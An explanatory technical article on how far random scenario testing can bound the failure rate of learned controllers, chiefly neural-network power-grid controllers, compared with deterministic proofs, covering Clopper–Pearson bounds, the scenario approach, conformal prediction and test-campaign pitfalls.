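# Statistical risk bounds from scenario testing of learned controllers, compared with deterministic guarantees

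## The two kinds of claim about a learned controller

A learned controller is a control rule, usually a neural network, that engineers train instead of writing by hand. Researchers have built such controllers for power grids, cars, robots and aircraft. Before one runs real equipment, somebody has to produce evidence that it will not do harm, and people usually aim for one of two claims. A deterministic guarantee is a proof that the controller meets a stated requirement under every condition in a stated set, given a stated model of the system. A statistical bound is an upper limit, at a stated confidence level, on how often the controller fails, which testers obtain by running the controller on randomly drawn cases. People may describe both claims as "the controller is safe", but a controller can satisfy either one while violating the other.

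An engineer can read hand-written control software and trace what happens when a given power line fails. This doesn't work for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on a table of numbers, often many thousands of them, which training adjusts by trial and error to raise a score. The program that runs the network is short and much the same for every network. It repeatedly multiplies its inputs by numbers from the table and applies a simple function. There is no line such as "if the northern line trips, lower generator 4", so an engineer could read every number and still not know what the controller will do in a situation that nobody has run.

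### A controller on a transmission grid

A transmission grid carries power over high-voltage lines between substations. Physics determines how power spreads over the lines, so an operator can relieve an overloaded line only indirectly. One way is redispatch, which means ordering some generators to produce more and others less than planned. Another is switching, which means opening or closing lines. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) explain in *Power Grid Topology Control* that switching a line shifts flows across the whole network and needs only existing circuit breakers, whereas changing generation acts more locally and costs more.

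Working with grid operators, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) built *RL2Grid*, a set of simulated grids on which researchers can train neural networks to do this job. Every five minutes of simulated time, the controller receives the output of each generator, the demand, and the state of each line, and picks an action. A run lasts a month but ends early if supply falls short of demand or part of the grid is cut off from the rest. Lines go out of service for planned maintenance, and on some grids a simulated opponent also cuts lines at random without warning. The largest grids have 118 substations, 186 lines and 62 generators, and a single substation can have more than 65,000 possible configurations.

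The running example is a neural network that controls a power grid by switching lines and redispatching generators. Testers subject it to line outages, demand surges and attacks. It fails if customers lose power, which grid engineers call loss of load.

When a power grid loses a line, the power that line carried moves to other lines at once. In the RL2Grid simulator, a line that stays overloaded for more than two steps also disconnects, which pushes its power onto the remaining lines. A cascading failure is a sequence in which each outage makes further outages more likely.

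The results in RL2Grid depended heavily on the size of the grid. With a standard training algorithm and a simple rule to do nothing while all lines had spare capacity, the controller kept the grid with 14 substations running for 99% of the time steps. On the larger grids, no reported combination of algorithm and rule exceeded 29% of the time steps, with training limited to 48 hours. Marchesini and colleagues also tried adding penalties for safety violations to the training score on the small grid, but the resulting controllers overloaded lines more severely than the ones trained without penalties.

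### Scenarios, and the distribution they come from

A scenario is one complete test case: a starting state, demand, faults and attacks over a fixed period. The operational distribution, which software engineers call the operational profile, gives the probability of each scenario in real use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025), a paper on autonomous vehicles, defines the failure probability, p, as the sum of the probabilities of all scenarios in which the system fails. This is the chance that the system fails in one scenario drawn at random from the operational distribution.

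Therefore, p depends on both the controller and the distribution, and changing the distribution can change p even if the controller stays the same.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a contest entry built for week-long scenarios with attacks on lines. The controller is hand-designed, with no learned decision rule. The contest's simulated attacker never starts an attack in a region where one of its target lines is already out of service, so the controller deliberately keeps one such line per region disconnected. Only 62 attacks took place over 764 local test runs, compared with 2,378 when the team turned this tactic off. The team notes that an attacker free to pick another line could exploit the redundancy lost by disconnecting these lines. Any failure rate from those runs therefore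 applies only to the contest's attacker.

The scenarios also have to be new to the controller. Held-out scenarios are test scenarios that played no part in training, tuning or choosing it, and the last condition is easy to break. In the contest's validation phase, Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran 33 evaluations of 14 variants on 208 scenarios and used the results to decide which mechanisms to keep. The submitted controller completed 184 of these scenarios, but the team had selected it partly because it did well on them. A less biased figure comes from a second set of 208, which the organisers kept back until the end. The controller completed 189 of those and failed 19, or roughly one week in eleven.

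Published survival figures need some care for similar reasons. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports 98.43% "survivability" on the 14-substation grid for a neural network combined with a search over future actions. This is an average over time (7,937 of 8,064 steps), so it doesn't determine how many runs failed. About 1.6% of runs failed if every failing run collapsed at the very start, about 3% if they collapsed halfway through, and possibly far more if they collapsed near the end. It is also unclear whether the runs were held out from training, since the text describes a reserved tenth of the data while the caption of the results table refers to training data. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) avoids both problems by reporting results on data excluded from training and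 giving the share of runs completed alongside the share of steps.

### The two claims side by side

Write x for a scenario, X for a set of scenarios and D for a distribution over scenarios. The two claims are then:

- Deterministic: for every x in X, the controller does not fail on x.
- Statistical: P(the controller fails on x) ≤ ε when x comes from D, with confidence 1 − β.

Here ε is the largest failure probability the claim allows, and β is the largest chance that the test campaign produces a false bound.

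The deterministic claim requires a model of the system. It contains no probabilities and requires no assumption about which scenarios are common. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation that gives the system's motion for every state and control input. Under a fixed controller, a set of states is "forward invariant" if every trajectory that starts in the set remains in it. If the set also contains only permitted states, no trajectory that starts in it leads to failure. One of the paper's examples is a model car that has to stay on a track at a speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second. A proof for that car does not cover what happens when it enters a bend at 2 metres per second, or when its tyres slip in a way that the equation leaves out.

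Grid operators have long used a deterministic requirement called N-1 security, under which a network of N components must withstand the loss of any one of them. N-k security extends this to the loss of any k. The largest grid in RL2Grid has 248 ways to lose one line or generator, so an operator can check them all for a single moment of operation. But there are 17,205 ways to lose two lines and over a million ways to lose three. Demand and wind also vary continuously, so a check at one moment doesn't cover the next. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that the opponent in their benchmark cuts lines at random, which they consider a weakness, and would like future versions to cover single failures exhaustively or with an adversary tailored to the controller.

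The statistical claim does not imply the deterministic one, even if the only difference between them is random versus exhaustive checking. Suppose each scenario cuts exactly one of the 186 lines, all equally likely. A controller that copes with 185 of the losses but blacks out the grid whenever the remaining line is cut has a failure probability of 1/186, or about 0.54%. It satisfies the claim of at most 1% failures but is not N-1 secure. Someone who knows which line to cut can cause the blackout every time.

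Conversely, suppose an engineer proves that the controller survives every single-line outage as long as demand stays below the forecast peak. Suppose also that 3% of scenarios under D fall outside X, the set the proof covers, because demand exceeds the forecast or two lines fail together. The proof can be correct even if the controller fails in all of those scenarios, which gives p = 3%. If D never produces a scenario outside X, the proof gives p = 0 within the model. Otherwise, someone has to estimate how often real scenarios fall outside X, which depends on weather and equipment and cannot be determined by analyzing the controller.

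Both claims are also subject to the simulation gap, the difference between how the simulator and the real system behave under the same inputs. For instance, RL2Grid uses realistic but synthetic demand data and acknowledges that automatically disconnecting overloaded lines doesn't fully match real practice. Drawing more scenarios from the same simulator doesn't reduce this gap.

### What the 1% and the 95% refer to

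If testers draw 299 held-out scenarios at random from D and the controller fails in none of them, they can claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most 1%. The 95% describes how reliably the testing procedure gives a correct bound.

A controller that fails in slightly more than 1% of scenarios has a chance of about 0.99^299, or just under 5%, of getting through 299 independent scenarios without a failure, and a worse controller has a smaller chance. So testers who claim a failure rate of at most 1% only after a campaign with no failures will make that claim falsely in at most one campaign out of twenty, whatever controller they test. The confidence level is the guaranteed share of repeated campaigns in which the method gives a true bound.

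The 95% describes how reliably the test rejects controllers that fail in more than 1% of scenarios. It is not the probability that a controller which passed meets that limit, and even a controller that meets it may still fail in one scenario out of a hundred. If a laboratory trains 1,000 controllers that all fail in slightly more than 1% of scenarios, about 50 of them will pass every test by luck. The claim will be false for all 50, although the method has worked exactly as promised. In a laboratory where all the controllers are well within the limit, every such claim would be true.

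The two laboratories differ in the quality of their controllers before testing, and the 299 results alone do not contain that information. Finding the probability that *this* controller meets the limit requires a prior judgement about it, updated on the test results, which is the Bayesian approach. According to Zhao and colleagues, various standards require the first kind of confidence, which concerns repeated campaigns. Bayesian methods can sometimes reach sufficient confidence with less data, but the result is only as reliable as the prior.

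How much risk a 1% bound on failure per scenario allows depends on how long each scenario lasts and how often it occurs. If the grid meets one such scenario a day, a controller that fails in 1% of them loses load 3.65 times a year on average. If the days are independent, its chance of going a year without a failure is 0.99^365, or about 2.6%. If each scenario covers a month of ordinary operation, as in RL2Grid, the same 1% failure rate means an average of one failure every eight years or slightly more.

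### What grid operators examine today

Hendrik Hamann, a chief AI scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, said in July 2026 that the power grid faces billions of plausible scenarios and that "we only analyze a few" (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). Order No. 1920, a US federal rule, requires at least three scenarios for long-term regional planning (Christiansen, *Order No. 1920 in a Nutshell*).

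Hamann has a stake in the matter, since ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model* names him as head of a project meant to run a billion grid simulations a day. His remark also fits planning studies better than control rooms. PNNL's *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (2024) describes standards that require a reliability assessment every 30 minutes, and large operators check thousands of possible outages within minutes. Those checks concern the grid's current state, though, and they are close to the deterministic kind because operators work through a list of outages one by one.

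Planners choose the planning scenarios because they are instructive, rather than drawing them from a distribution. Testing on a hand-picked list may well uncover serious faults, but a clean result gives no upper limit on p, however long the list is. A billion simulations a day would support such a limit only if the distribution they came from were also stated. Zhao and colleagues describe the same difficulty with vehicles, where a tester can fully cover a chosen set of criteria and still not know the remaining risk.

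## How many scenarios a bound needs

If testers draw scenarios at random from a stated distribution instead of picking them by hand, they can use elementary probability to derive an upper limit on p. Each scenario either ends in failure or doesn't, so the mathematics is the same as for repeated tosses of a biased coin.

### Campaigns without a failure

A controller with failure probability p gets through one random scenario with probability 1 − p, and through n independent scenarios with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers who accept a 5% risk of making a false claim need an n so large that a controller at the limit has at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

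(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Claimed limit on p | Failure-free scenarios needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 10^-9 | about 3 billion |

A limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many scenarios. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is close to 3/p. Conversely, n scenarios without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

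The rule of three gives slightly too high a limit when n is small. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *REIN* (2026), a paper on language models, uses this expression to bound the chance that a model can solve a problem on which every sampled attempt has failed. For eight attempts, the exact limit is 31.23% and the rule of three gives 37.5%. For 64 attempts, the limits are 4.57% and 4.69%.

The number of scenarios needed does not depend on the size of the grid or the number of weights in the neural network. A controller for 118 substations needs the same 299 scenarios as a controller for 14, although each scenario takes longer to simulate. This is a large part of the appeal of random testing for learned controllers, since exhaustive checks and proofs usually get much harder as the system grows.

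*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to check another method. Its software plans temperature, water, light and carbon dioxide for a simulated vertical farm and approves a plan only if the chance of missing the target yield is at most 5%. In 200 simulated growing seasons, the software approved 155 plans, and all 155 met the target. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate among approved plans is therefore 1.9%, below the 5% allowed.

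### Campaigns with some failures

Learned grid controllers rarely have clean records, and testers can still compute a bound when they see k failures in n scenarios. The upper limit is the value of p at which a result that good, meaning k failures or fewer, would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n scenarios end in failure. The solution is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which reduces to the zero-failure formula when k = 0. To claim p ≤ 1%, testers need 473 scenarios if one ends in failure and 628 if two do.

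The longer campaigns, which allow a few failures, are more likely to pass good controllers. A controller that fails in 0.1% of scenarios, a tenth of the claimed 1% limit, has only a 74% chance of completing 299 scenarios without a failure, but a 97% chance of failing at most two of 628. A controller that fails in just over 1% of scenarios has less than a 5% chance of passing either test.

The contest entry by Krame Kadurha and colleagues failed in 19 of the 208 weeks the organisers had kept back, an observed rate of 9.1%. If those weeks were independent draws from one distribution, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 13%.

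Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, show that tolerating a few failures in the sample can enlarge the region certified as safe. Their neural network identifies starting positions from which three simulated cars can avoid each other. An earlier method could certify only a region with no sampled failures, so a few bad points forced it to exclude many safe starting positions. When Lin and Bansal allowed some failures and accounted for them in the bound, the certified volume rose from 0.56 to 0.81, while the certified safety level fell from 99.999% to 99.974%.

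The simpler interval taught in many textbooks, the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error, is unreliable when failures are rare, which is the case that matters most in safety testing. With no failures the estimated error is zero, so ten clean runs would give an interval containing only p = 0. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests controllers trained by reinforcement learning, rejects this interval as unsafe near p = 0 and uses Clopper–Pearson instead. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also prefers Clopper–Pearson, because its stated confidence holds at any sample size.

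Another common tool is Hoeffding's inequality. It gives the following upper limit at confidence 1 − β:

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/β) / 2n).

With no failures and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 14,979 scenarios to bound the failure rate at 1%, about fifty times the 299 required by the exact calculation. For a limit of 0.1%, the factor is about 500. The inequality requires so many because its margin must be wide enough for a fair coin, whose results vary widely, and doesn't shrink for a coin that almost always lands the same way, whose results vary much less. A short derivation in *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026), a paper on motion planning, implies that the Clopper–Pearson limit never exceeds the observed rate by more than the square-root term. So for plain counts of failures, the only reason to use Hoeffding's inequality is that it is easy to work out by hand.

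Hoeffding's inequality is most useful for quantities that can take any value between two known limits. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) proves that the system behaves safely whatever the neural network proposes, provided the model of the system is exact. The proof does not establish how often the system applies the network's proposals, or how its running cost compares with that of a conventional optimiser. The paper scales both quantities to between 0 and 1 and bounds their averages with Hoeffding's inequality. Because the proof covers safety within the model, sampling has to cover only performance, which takes fewer scenarios than bounding the probability of a rare disaster.

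### Confidence is cheap and rarity is expensive

If the testers accept a chance β of a false bound (0.05 in the calculations above), the zero-failure formula becomes n ≈ ln(1/β)/p. Because n grows with the logarithm of 1/β, a much smaller β requires relatively few extra scenarios. For a limit of 1%, 95% confidence takes 299 scenarios, 99% takes 459 and 99.9% takes 688. Lin and Bansal set β to 10^-16, which they regard as too small to matter in practice. With no failures and a 1% limit, this would take 3,666 scenarios, about twelve times as many as 95% confidence. Lowering the limit on p from 1% to 0.01% at the same β takes about a hundred times as many scenarios.

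This makes a very high confidence level easy to reach, but it deserves less weight than it tends to get because it covers only the risk of an unlucky draw of scenarios. If the simulator doesn't include ice storms, lowering β from 0.05 to 10^-16 adds no information about how the controller handles them.

### Bounding a failure rate and estimating it

After 299 scenarios without a failure, the true failure probability could be 0.9% or one in a trillion. An upper limit may be enough for permission to operate. But two controllers that both pass the test may have very different failure probabilities, and the test can't rank them. Grid operators also need a rough estimate of the risk to weigh threats against the cost of countermeasures, as *Robust estimation of risks from small samples* (2013) describes.

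Estimating a failure probability requires observing failures. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2013), in *How Many Occurrences of Rare Blackout Events Are Needed*, calculate that a rare event must occur 11 times for an estimate of its probability to be within a factor of 2 at 95% confidence. A quick check gives a similar answer, since a campaign long enough to produce 11 failures on average will produce between 6 and 22, roughly half to double the expected number, about 96% of the time.

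Observing 11 failures takes about 1,100 scenarios on average if the controller fails in 1% of them, and about 110,000 if it fails in 0.01%. Supporting an upper limit of 0.01% would take 29,956 scenarios without a failure, so at a given failure rate, estimation takes less than four times as many scenarios as bounding. But the failure rate is unknown, and a very good controller may not produce 11 failures in any test campaign of practical size. Rare-event simulation, which makes failures frequent in the simulator and corrects the estimate afterwards, is largely meant to solve this problem.

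### Bounding the size of the loss

A count of failures doesn't distinguish a blackout of one village from a blackout of a whole region. Testers can instead record how much load is lost in each scenario, and some statements about the size of the loss require no more scenarios than a bound on p.

If testers run 299 random scenarios and the worst loses 400 megawatts, they can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lose more than that. This is because, if more than 1% of scenarios exceed a given loss level, the chance that all 299 tests stay at or below it is less than 0.99^299, which is just under 5%. In *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) prove more generally that the largest of N sampled losses is an upper bound on the loss that a fraction ε of cases exceed, with confidence of at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N. The result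 holds for any distribution. The loss that a fraction ε of cases exceed is a quantile, which financial analysts call the value-at-risk.

Akella and colleagues tested the method on three known distributions at four values of ε, with 30 trials of 5,000 samples for each combination, and all 360 bounds held. Some were very loose, because the largest of 5,000 losses is usually far above the level that 1% of cases exceed. With that many scenarios, roughly the 39th-largest loss is enough to bound that level at 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson sum gives this rank, since setting the bound below some of the observed losses is the same as tolerating that many failures.

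For robots, the paper replaces loss with a safety margin that is negative when the robot breaks its requirement. If every sampled run has a positive margin, the smallest margin bounds the share of starting conditions from which the robot could break its requirement. Akella and colleagues draw the starting conditions uniformly, so this share is measured by volume. It equals a share of real operation only if the robot starts from all of them equally often.

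A 99% quantile doesn't show how bad the losses are in the remaining 1% of scenarios. People often use the average loss for that, but without a known maximum loss, no number of random scenarios can give a finite upper limit on the average. Suppose a controller blacks out an entire 10,000-megawatt grid in one scenario out of 10,000 and loses nothing in the rest. The average loss is 1 megawatt per scenario, but a campaign of 299 scenarios misses the blackout 97% of the time and then shows an average of zero. If the blackout were ten times larger, the true average would be ten times larger too, but the campaigns that miss it would still show zero.

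A known maximum loss B puts a limit on the average loss. If 299 scenarios show no loss, then p ≤ 1% at 95% confidence and the average loss is at most 1% of B, or 100 megawatts on this grid. If some scenarios show losses, Hoeffding's inequality applies with its square-root term multiplied by B. Reducing that term to 100 megawatts takes 14,979 scenarios, as before.

Conditional value-at-risk is the average over the worst scenarios, such as the worst 1%. It also needs a known maximum, and it is even harder to estimate because only about one scenario in a hundred contributes to it. By the same calculation, about 15,000 scenarios would have to fall in the worst 1%, which requires about 1.5 million in total. Lefringhausen and colleagues use this measure to steer their planner towards cautious plans, but they approve plans by counting violations.

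The power lost on a grid cannot exceed total demand, but the cost to customers has no such limit. In *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, Ahmad and Dobson (2025) found that the cost of large outages varies over several orders of magnitude, so much that they consider its average impractical to estimate. They propose averaging the logarithm of the cost instead. This average is far more stable, but it measures something different, because it gives the largest blackouts much less weight than they have in the total cost.

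### When the same scenarios shaped the controller

The simple bound applies only if the controller was fixed before the test scenarios were drawn. If engineers also used those scenarios to design the controller, the scenarios are no longer held out. Control theorists have a method for this case called the scenario approach.

The designer chooses d numbers, such as the gains of a feedback rule, to minimise a cost while meeting a requirement in each of N random scenarios. Write V for the probability that the finished design breaks the requirement in a new scenario. Under the conditions discussed below,

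P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, d − 1.

Campi and Garatti (2007), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Robust Convex Programs*, proved this bound and showed that no tighter bound holds in general, because this one holds with equality for one class of problems.

The right-hand side is the Clopper–Pearson sum with d − 1 in place of k. Fitting d parameters to the scenarios therefore requires as many scenarios as a separate test with d − 1 failures would need for the same bound. For ε = 1% at 95% confidence, the designer needs 299 scenarios with one free parameter and about 1,570 with ten.

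The proof depends on how few scenarios determine the design. The main condition is convexity, which means that if two designs both meet the requirement in a given scenario, any weighted average of them does too. In a convex problem with d parameters, at most d of the N scenarios determine the best design, and deleting any one of the others would not change it. These other scenarios work rather like held-out data.

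A neural network doesn't meet this condition. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) assumes that the requirement is convex in the design parameters for each fixed scenario and that the design problem always has exactly one solution. According to *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013), the single-solution assumption is mostly harmless, since a tie-breaking rule restores it. Convexity is the main obstacle. Swapping two of a trained network's internal units, together with their connections, leaves the controller unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights generally produces a different controller, and perhaps a bad one. Training also may not find the best solution, or one that handles every training scenario. Even if the formula were applied to a network with 10,000 weights, it would require a little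 over a million scenarios for the 1% limit.

More recent versions of the theory no longer require convexity. *Post-Design Verification in the Scenario Approach* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2025) uses a bound that depends on the size of the smallest group of scenarios that would have produced the same design by itself. Its example is a controller for an aircraft's sideways motion, with seven uncertain physical parameters. The design has 18 variables, and for 2,000 scenarios and β = 10^-7 the formula above would give a failure probability of at most about 2.4%. Only four of the scenarios determined the design, so the newer bound is 1.53%. Testing the design on 2,000 fresh scenarios without a failure would give a bound of 0.80% at the same confidence, but would require twice as many scenarios in all.

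The newer theory requires that the design not depend on the order of the scenarios, that it stay the same when someone adds scenarios it already handles, and that it change when someone adds one it doesn't handle. Ordinary network training fails the first two conditions, since the final weights depend on the order of the data and further examples shift them even if the network already handles those examples.

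With held-out scenarios, the bound for a network is as simple as the bound for a hand-written rule. Once training is over and the weights are fixed, new random scenarios are coin tosses with an unknown probability p, regardless of how the engineers arrived at the weights. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) compares holdout testing with scenario theory on the task of drawing a region that contains nearly all the states a system could reach, using 3,000 samples and a β of 10^-9. For an oscillator, using all 3,000 samples for the design and applying scenario theory took about 22 minutes and bounded the chance of a new state falling outside the region at 3.5%. Using 1,500 for the design and 1,500 for the test took 10 to 15 seconds and gave a bound of 1.8%.

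However, the limit depends on how the samples are split between design and testing. With only 10 samples left for testing, the limit was 87.4%, even though the region was good. With only 10 for design, the region was so poor that the limit was 77.6%. Holding out data wastes only computing time when a grid simulator can generate more examples. The usual complaint that held-out data wastes examples is serious when each example is a patient or a crashed aircraft.

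Dietrich and colleagues also consider turning a sampled bound into a deterministic guarantee by enlarging the region by a safety margin. They argue that this always requires an extra assumption about the system, such as a limit on how quickly its behaviour changes between neighbouring states, and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ten test values for each of six variables make a million combinations, and ten for each of the 62 generators in the largest RL2Grid system make 10^62. The statistical bound is independent of system size only because it allows failures between the samples.

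Conformal prediction, a related technique, also uses held-out scenarios, but it needs fewer of them and gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose testers record the loss in 99 held-out scenarios and then draw one more. Each of the 100 is equally likely to have the largest loss, so the new loss exceeds the previous 99 with a probability of at most 1%. That 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 the testers might have drawn. For the set they drew, the chance that a new scenario exceeds the largest of the 99 losses can be higher than 1%, and with a continuous loss this happens in 37% of campaigns. Reducing that 37% to 5% again takes 299 scenarios. Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction, the usual form of the method, reduces to a scenario approach.

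### Conditions on the test campaign

All of these numbers hold only if the draws are independent. Each draw is a complete scenario, because what happens at one moment depends on what happened just before. A four-week run at five-minute intervals contains 8,064 time steps but counts as one draw. Scenarios that share inputs can also be dependent, though this is harder to notice. If testers take 30 weeks of weather and make ten small variations of each, they have 300 runs. If all ten variations of each week end the same way, the runs carry only as much information as 30 draws, and 300 runs without a failure support a limit of 9.5% instead of 1%. Lefringhausen and colleagues used a sampling method that produces each draw by modifying the previous one, so they ran a separate chain of modifications for every scenario to avoid this dependence.

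The controller also has to stay frozen. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* fixes the network and all solver settings before drawing the test episodes, and draws them independently of training and model selection. If a controller fails in scenario 200 and the engineers retrain it, the earlier 199 results belong to a different controller. Rerunning the old scenarios doesn't fix this, because they influenced the retraining. A controller that keeps learning in service has no single failure probability p for a past test to bound.

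Testers must also decide beforehand when to stop. Suppose a team plans to claim p ≤ 1% after 299 scenarios without a failure. When one failure occurs, the team extends the test to 473 scenarios, planning to make the claim if there are no more failures. After a second failure, it extends the test to 628 on the same terms. Each test alone would pass a controller that fails in slightly more than 1% of scenarios just under 5% of the time, but with three chances to pass, the controller's total chance is about 9.3%. If the team could keep extending the test indefinitely, a controller with a failure rate very slightly above the limit would almost certainly pass eventually.

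Dividing β among the looks solves this problem. If each of three looks gets a third of the 5%, the first requires 408 clean scenarios instead of 299, and the overall risk of a false claim stays below 5%.

Testing several versions of a controller raises the same issue. If a laboratory tests 20 versions that all fail in slightly more than 1% of scenarios, each on its own 299 scenarios, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Dividing the 5% by 20 to correct for this raises the requirement to 597 scenarios without a failure per version. The requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of versions, so even 1,000 versions would need only 986 each. The correction works only if the count includes every version tested, even those the team abandoned early.

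The versions could share one set of scenarios if the team had fixed the list of versions before looking at any results. That rarely happens, because teams usually design each version to fix the failures of the last one. Lefringhausen and colleagues therefore draw a fresh set of 5,000 scenarios for every attempt. They allow at most eight attempts per plan and give each an eighth of the overall β of 0.001. The approval then holds for whichever successful candidate the software picks.

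### Failure rates near one in a billion

Some industries demand far smaller failure probabilities than 1%. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a required failure probability of 10^-9 for a 10-hour mission, or an average of about 10^10 hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with a single copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. One failure is also too few for a sound conclusion. By the zero-failure formula, 95% confidence requires about 3 billion missions without a failure, or roughly 340 years with the 10,000 copies.

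They also found that repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment they cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fault was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 faults were removed. But later faults cause failures ever more rarely, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. A team that retrains a network on each newly found failure faces the same growth in testing time, and also has to assume that retraining doesn't create new failures elsewhere.

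Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives K inputs per hour and each input takes a time R to test, the expected testing time until a failure appears is R × K × t / P, where t is the length of the mission and P its permitted failure probability. A flight-control computer with ten inputs per second, tested at 0.1 seconds per input, needs over a million years of testing. A system with one input per day and the same test time per input needs only 1.32 years. They don't expect this to help much in practice, because engineers can't choose K, slow systems usually do more computing per input, and someone also has to check whether each output was right.

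A grid controller is closer to the exception than an aircraft is. With one decision every five minutes, the formula gives about 380 years of computing time on one processor, or two weeks on 10,000. But it treats every decision as an independent trial, and on a grid each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place. It is safer to count each complete scenario as one trial, and a limit of 10^-9 per scenario then requires 3 billion scenarios. The Brookhaven project aims to run a billion grid simulations a day, and at that rate they would take three days.

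So fast simulation overcomes the elapsed-time obstacle that Butler and Finelli described, at least for systems that run much faster in a computer than in reality. The required number of scenarios stays the same, and each must still be an independent draw from the stated distribution. Fast simulation also makes the simulation gap matter more. If a simulator wrongly shows the grid surviving in one scenario out of 100,000, this hardly affects a claim that the failure probability is below 1%. But the real failure probability is then at least 10^-5, so a claim that it is below 10^-9 is false even if the grid survives all 3 billion simulated scenarios.

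## What random simulation campaigns have shown

Testers need only tens or hundreds of scenarios to bound a controller's risk of failure at 1% or 10%, and researchers have tested neural networks that control simulated robots and cars to about these limits. The results hold for the simulator and the distribution that produced the scenarios. Applying them to real equipment requires further assumptions, some of which testers can include as extra terms in the bound.

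### Tests of neural-network controllers

Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested three neural networks in simulation. One drives a small car up a hill, one makes a two-legged robot walk, and one holds a magnet at a chosen height above an electromagnet. Each run of the car or the robot started from a position and speed drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution, and the magnet was given a random target height.

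The researchers used statistical model checking to test whether each network's chance of meeting a requirement was above or below a threshold, for instance whether the car reaches the top within ten seconds in more than 90% of runs. Their software simulates runs in batches. After each batch, it computes the Clopper–Pearson confidence in the answer so far, and it stops once this reaches 95% or 99%.

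The random test needed between 2 and 330 runs on average, depending on the question. The counts are low because the questions were coarse. For the car and the magnet, the thresholds for the probability of success ranged from 30% to 90%, so even the strictest allowed one failure in ten. The number of runs also grows as the true probability gets closer to the threshold. With ten seconds allowed and 99% confidence, the test needed about 7 runs for the car at the 30% threshold and 160 at the 90% threshold. According to Zarei and colleagues, the robot's network, with two layers of 400 units, was too large for the proof tools of the time. The random test needed at most about 160 runs on average for this network.

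In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) set a stricter standard, a failure probability of at most 1% at 99% confidence. They worked in MuJoCo, a widely used robotics physics simulator, and began with 25 ready-made controllers from a public collection. A controller failed if the simulated body entered a state the benchmark counts as unhealthy, such as falling over. Only 6 of the 25 passed. None of the four humanoid controllers did, although their training had rewarded staying healthy.

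The check requires well over 1,000 random scenarios without a failure, so it can reject a controller whose failure rate is within the 1% limit. A controller that fails in 0.1% of scenarios has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000. Each of the 19 rejected controllers failed at least once in simulation, but the rejection alone doesn't show how often they fail.

Grid benchmarks and contests can also serve as random tests if researchers count complete runs instead of time steps, but the size of the test set limits how low a failure rate any entrant can demonstrate. In the contest that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered, the organisers held back 208 weeks. A controller that survived all of them would have a 95% upper limit of 1.4% on its failure rate, so no entrant could have supported a claim of 1% with those weeks alone.

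### Checking the confidence level itself

Researchers can check in a simulator whether a stated confidence level is true. They repeat the whole campaign many times and compare the resulting bounds with a value from a much larger sample.

In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) used three simulated robots to test bounds on the failure probability, the average cost, a quantile of the cost, and the average cost over the worst 30% of runs. The controllers were fixed sequences of 20 motor commands instead of neural networks, and only the starting state was random. They computed each bound from 100 runs at 80% confidence, repeated this 1,000 times with fresh runs, and estimated the true value from 10,000 runs. Each bound held in at least 80% of the repetitions. The bounds on the two averages were somewhat loose because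 they must allow for bad outcomes that the sample missed.

An 80% confidence level is low for a safety claim, but it suits this experiment because false bounds occur often enough to be counted.

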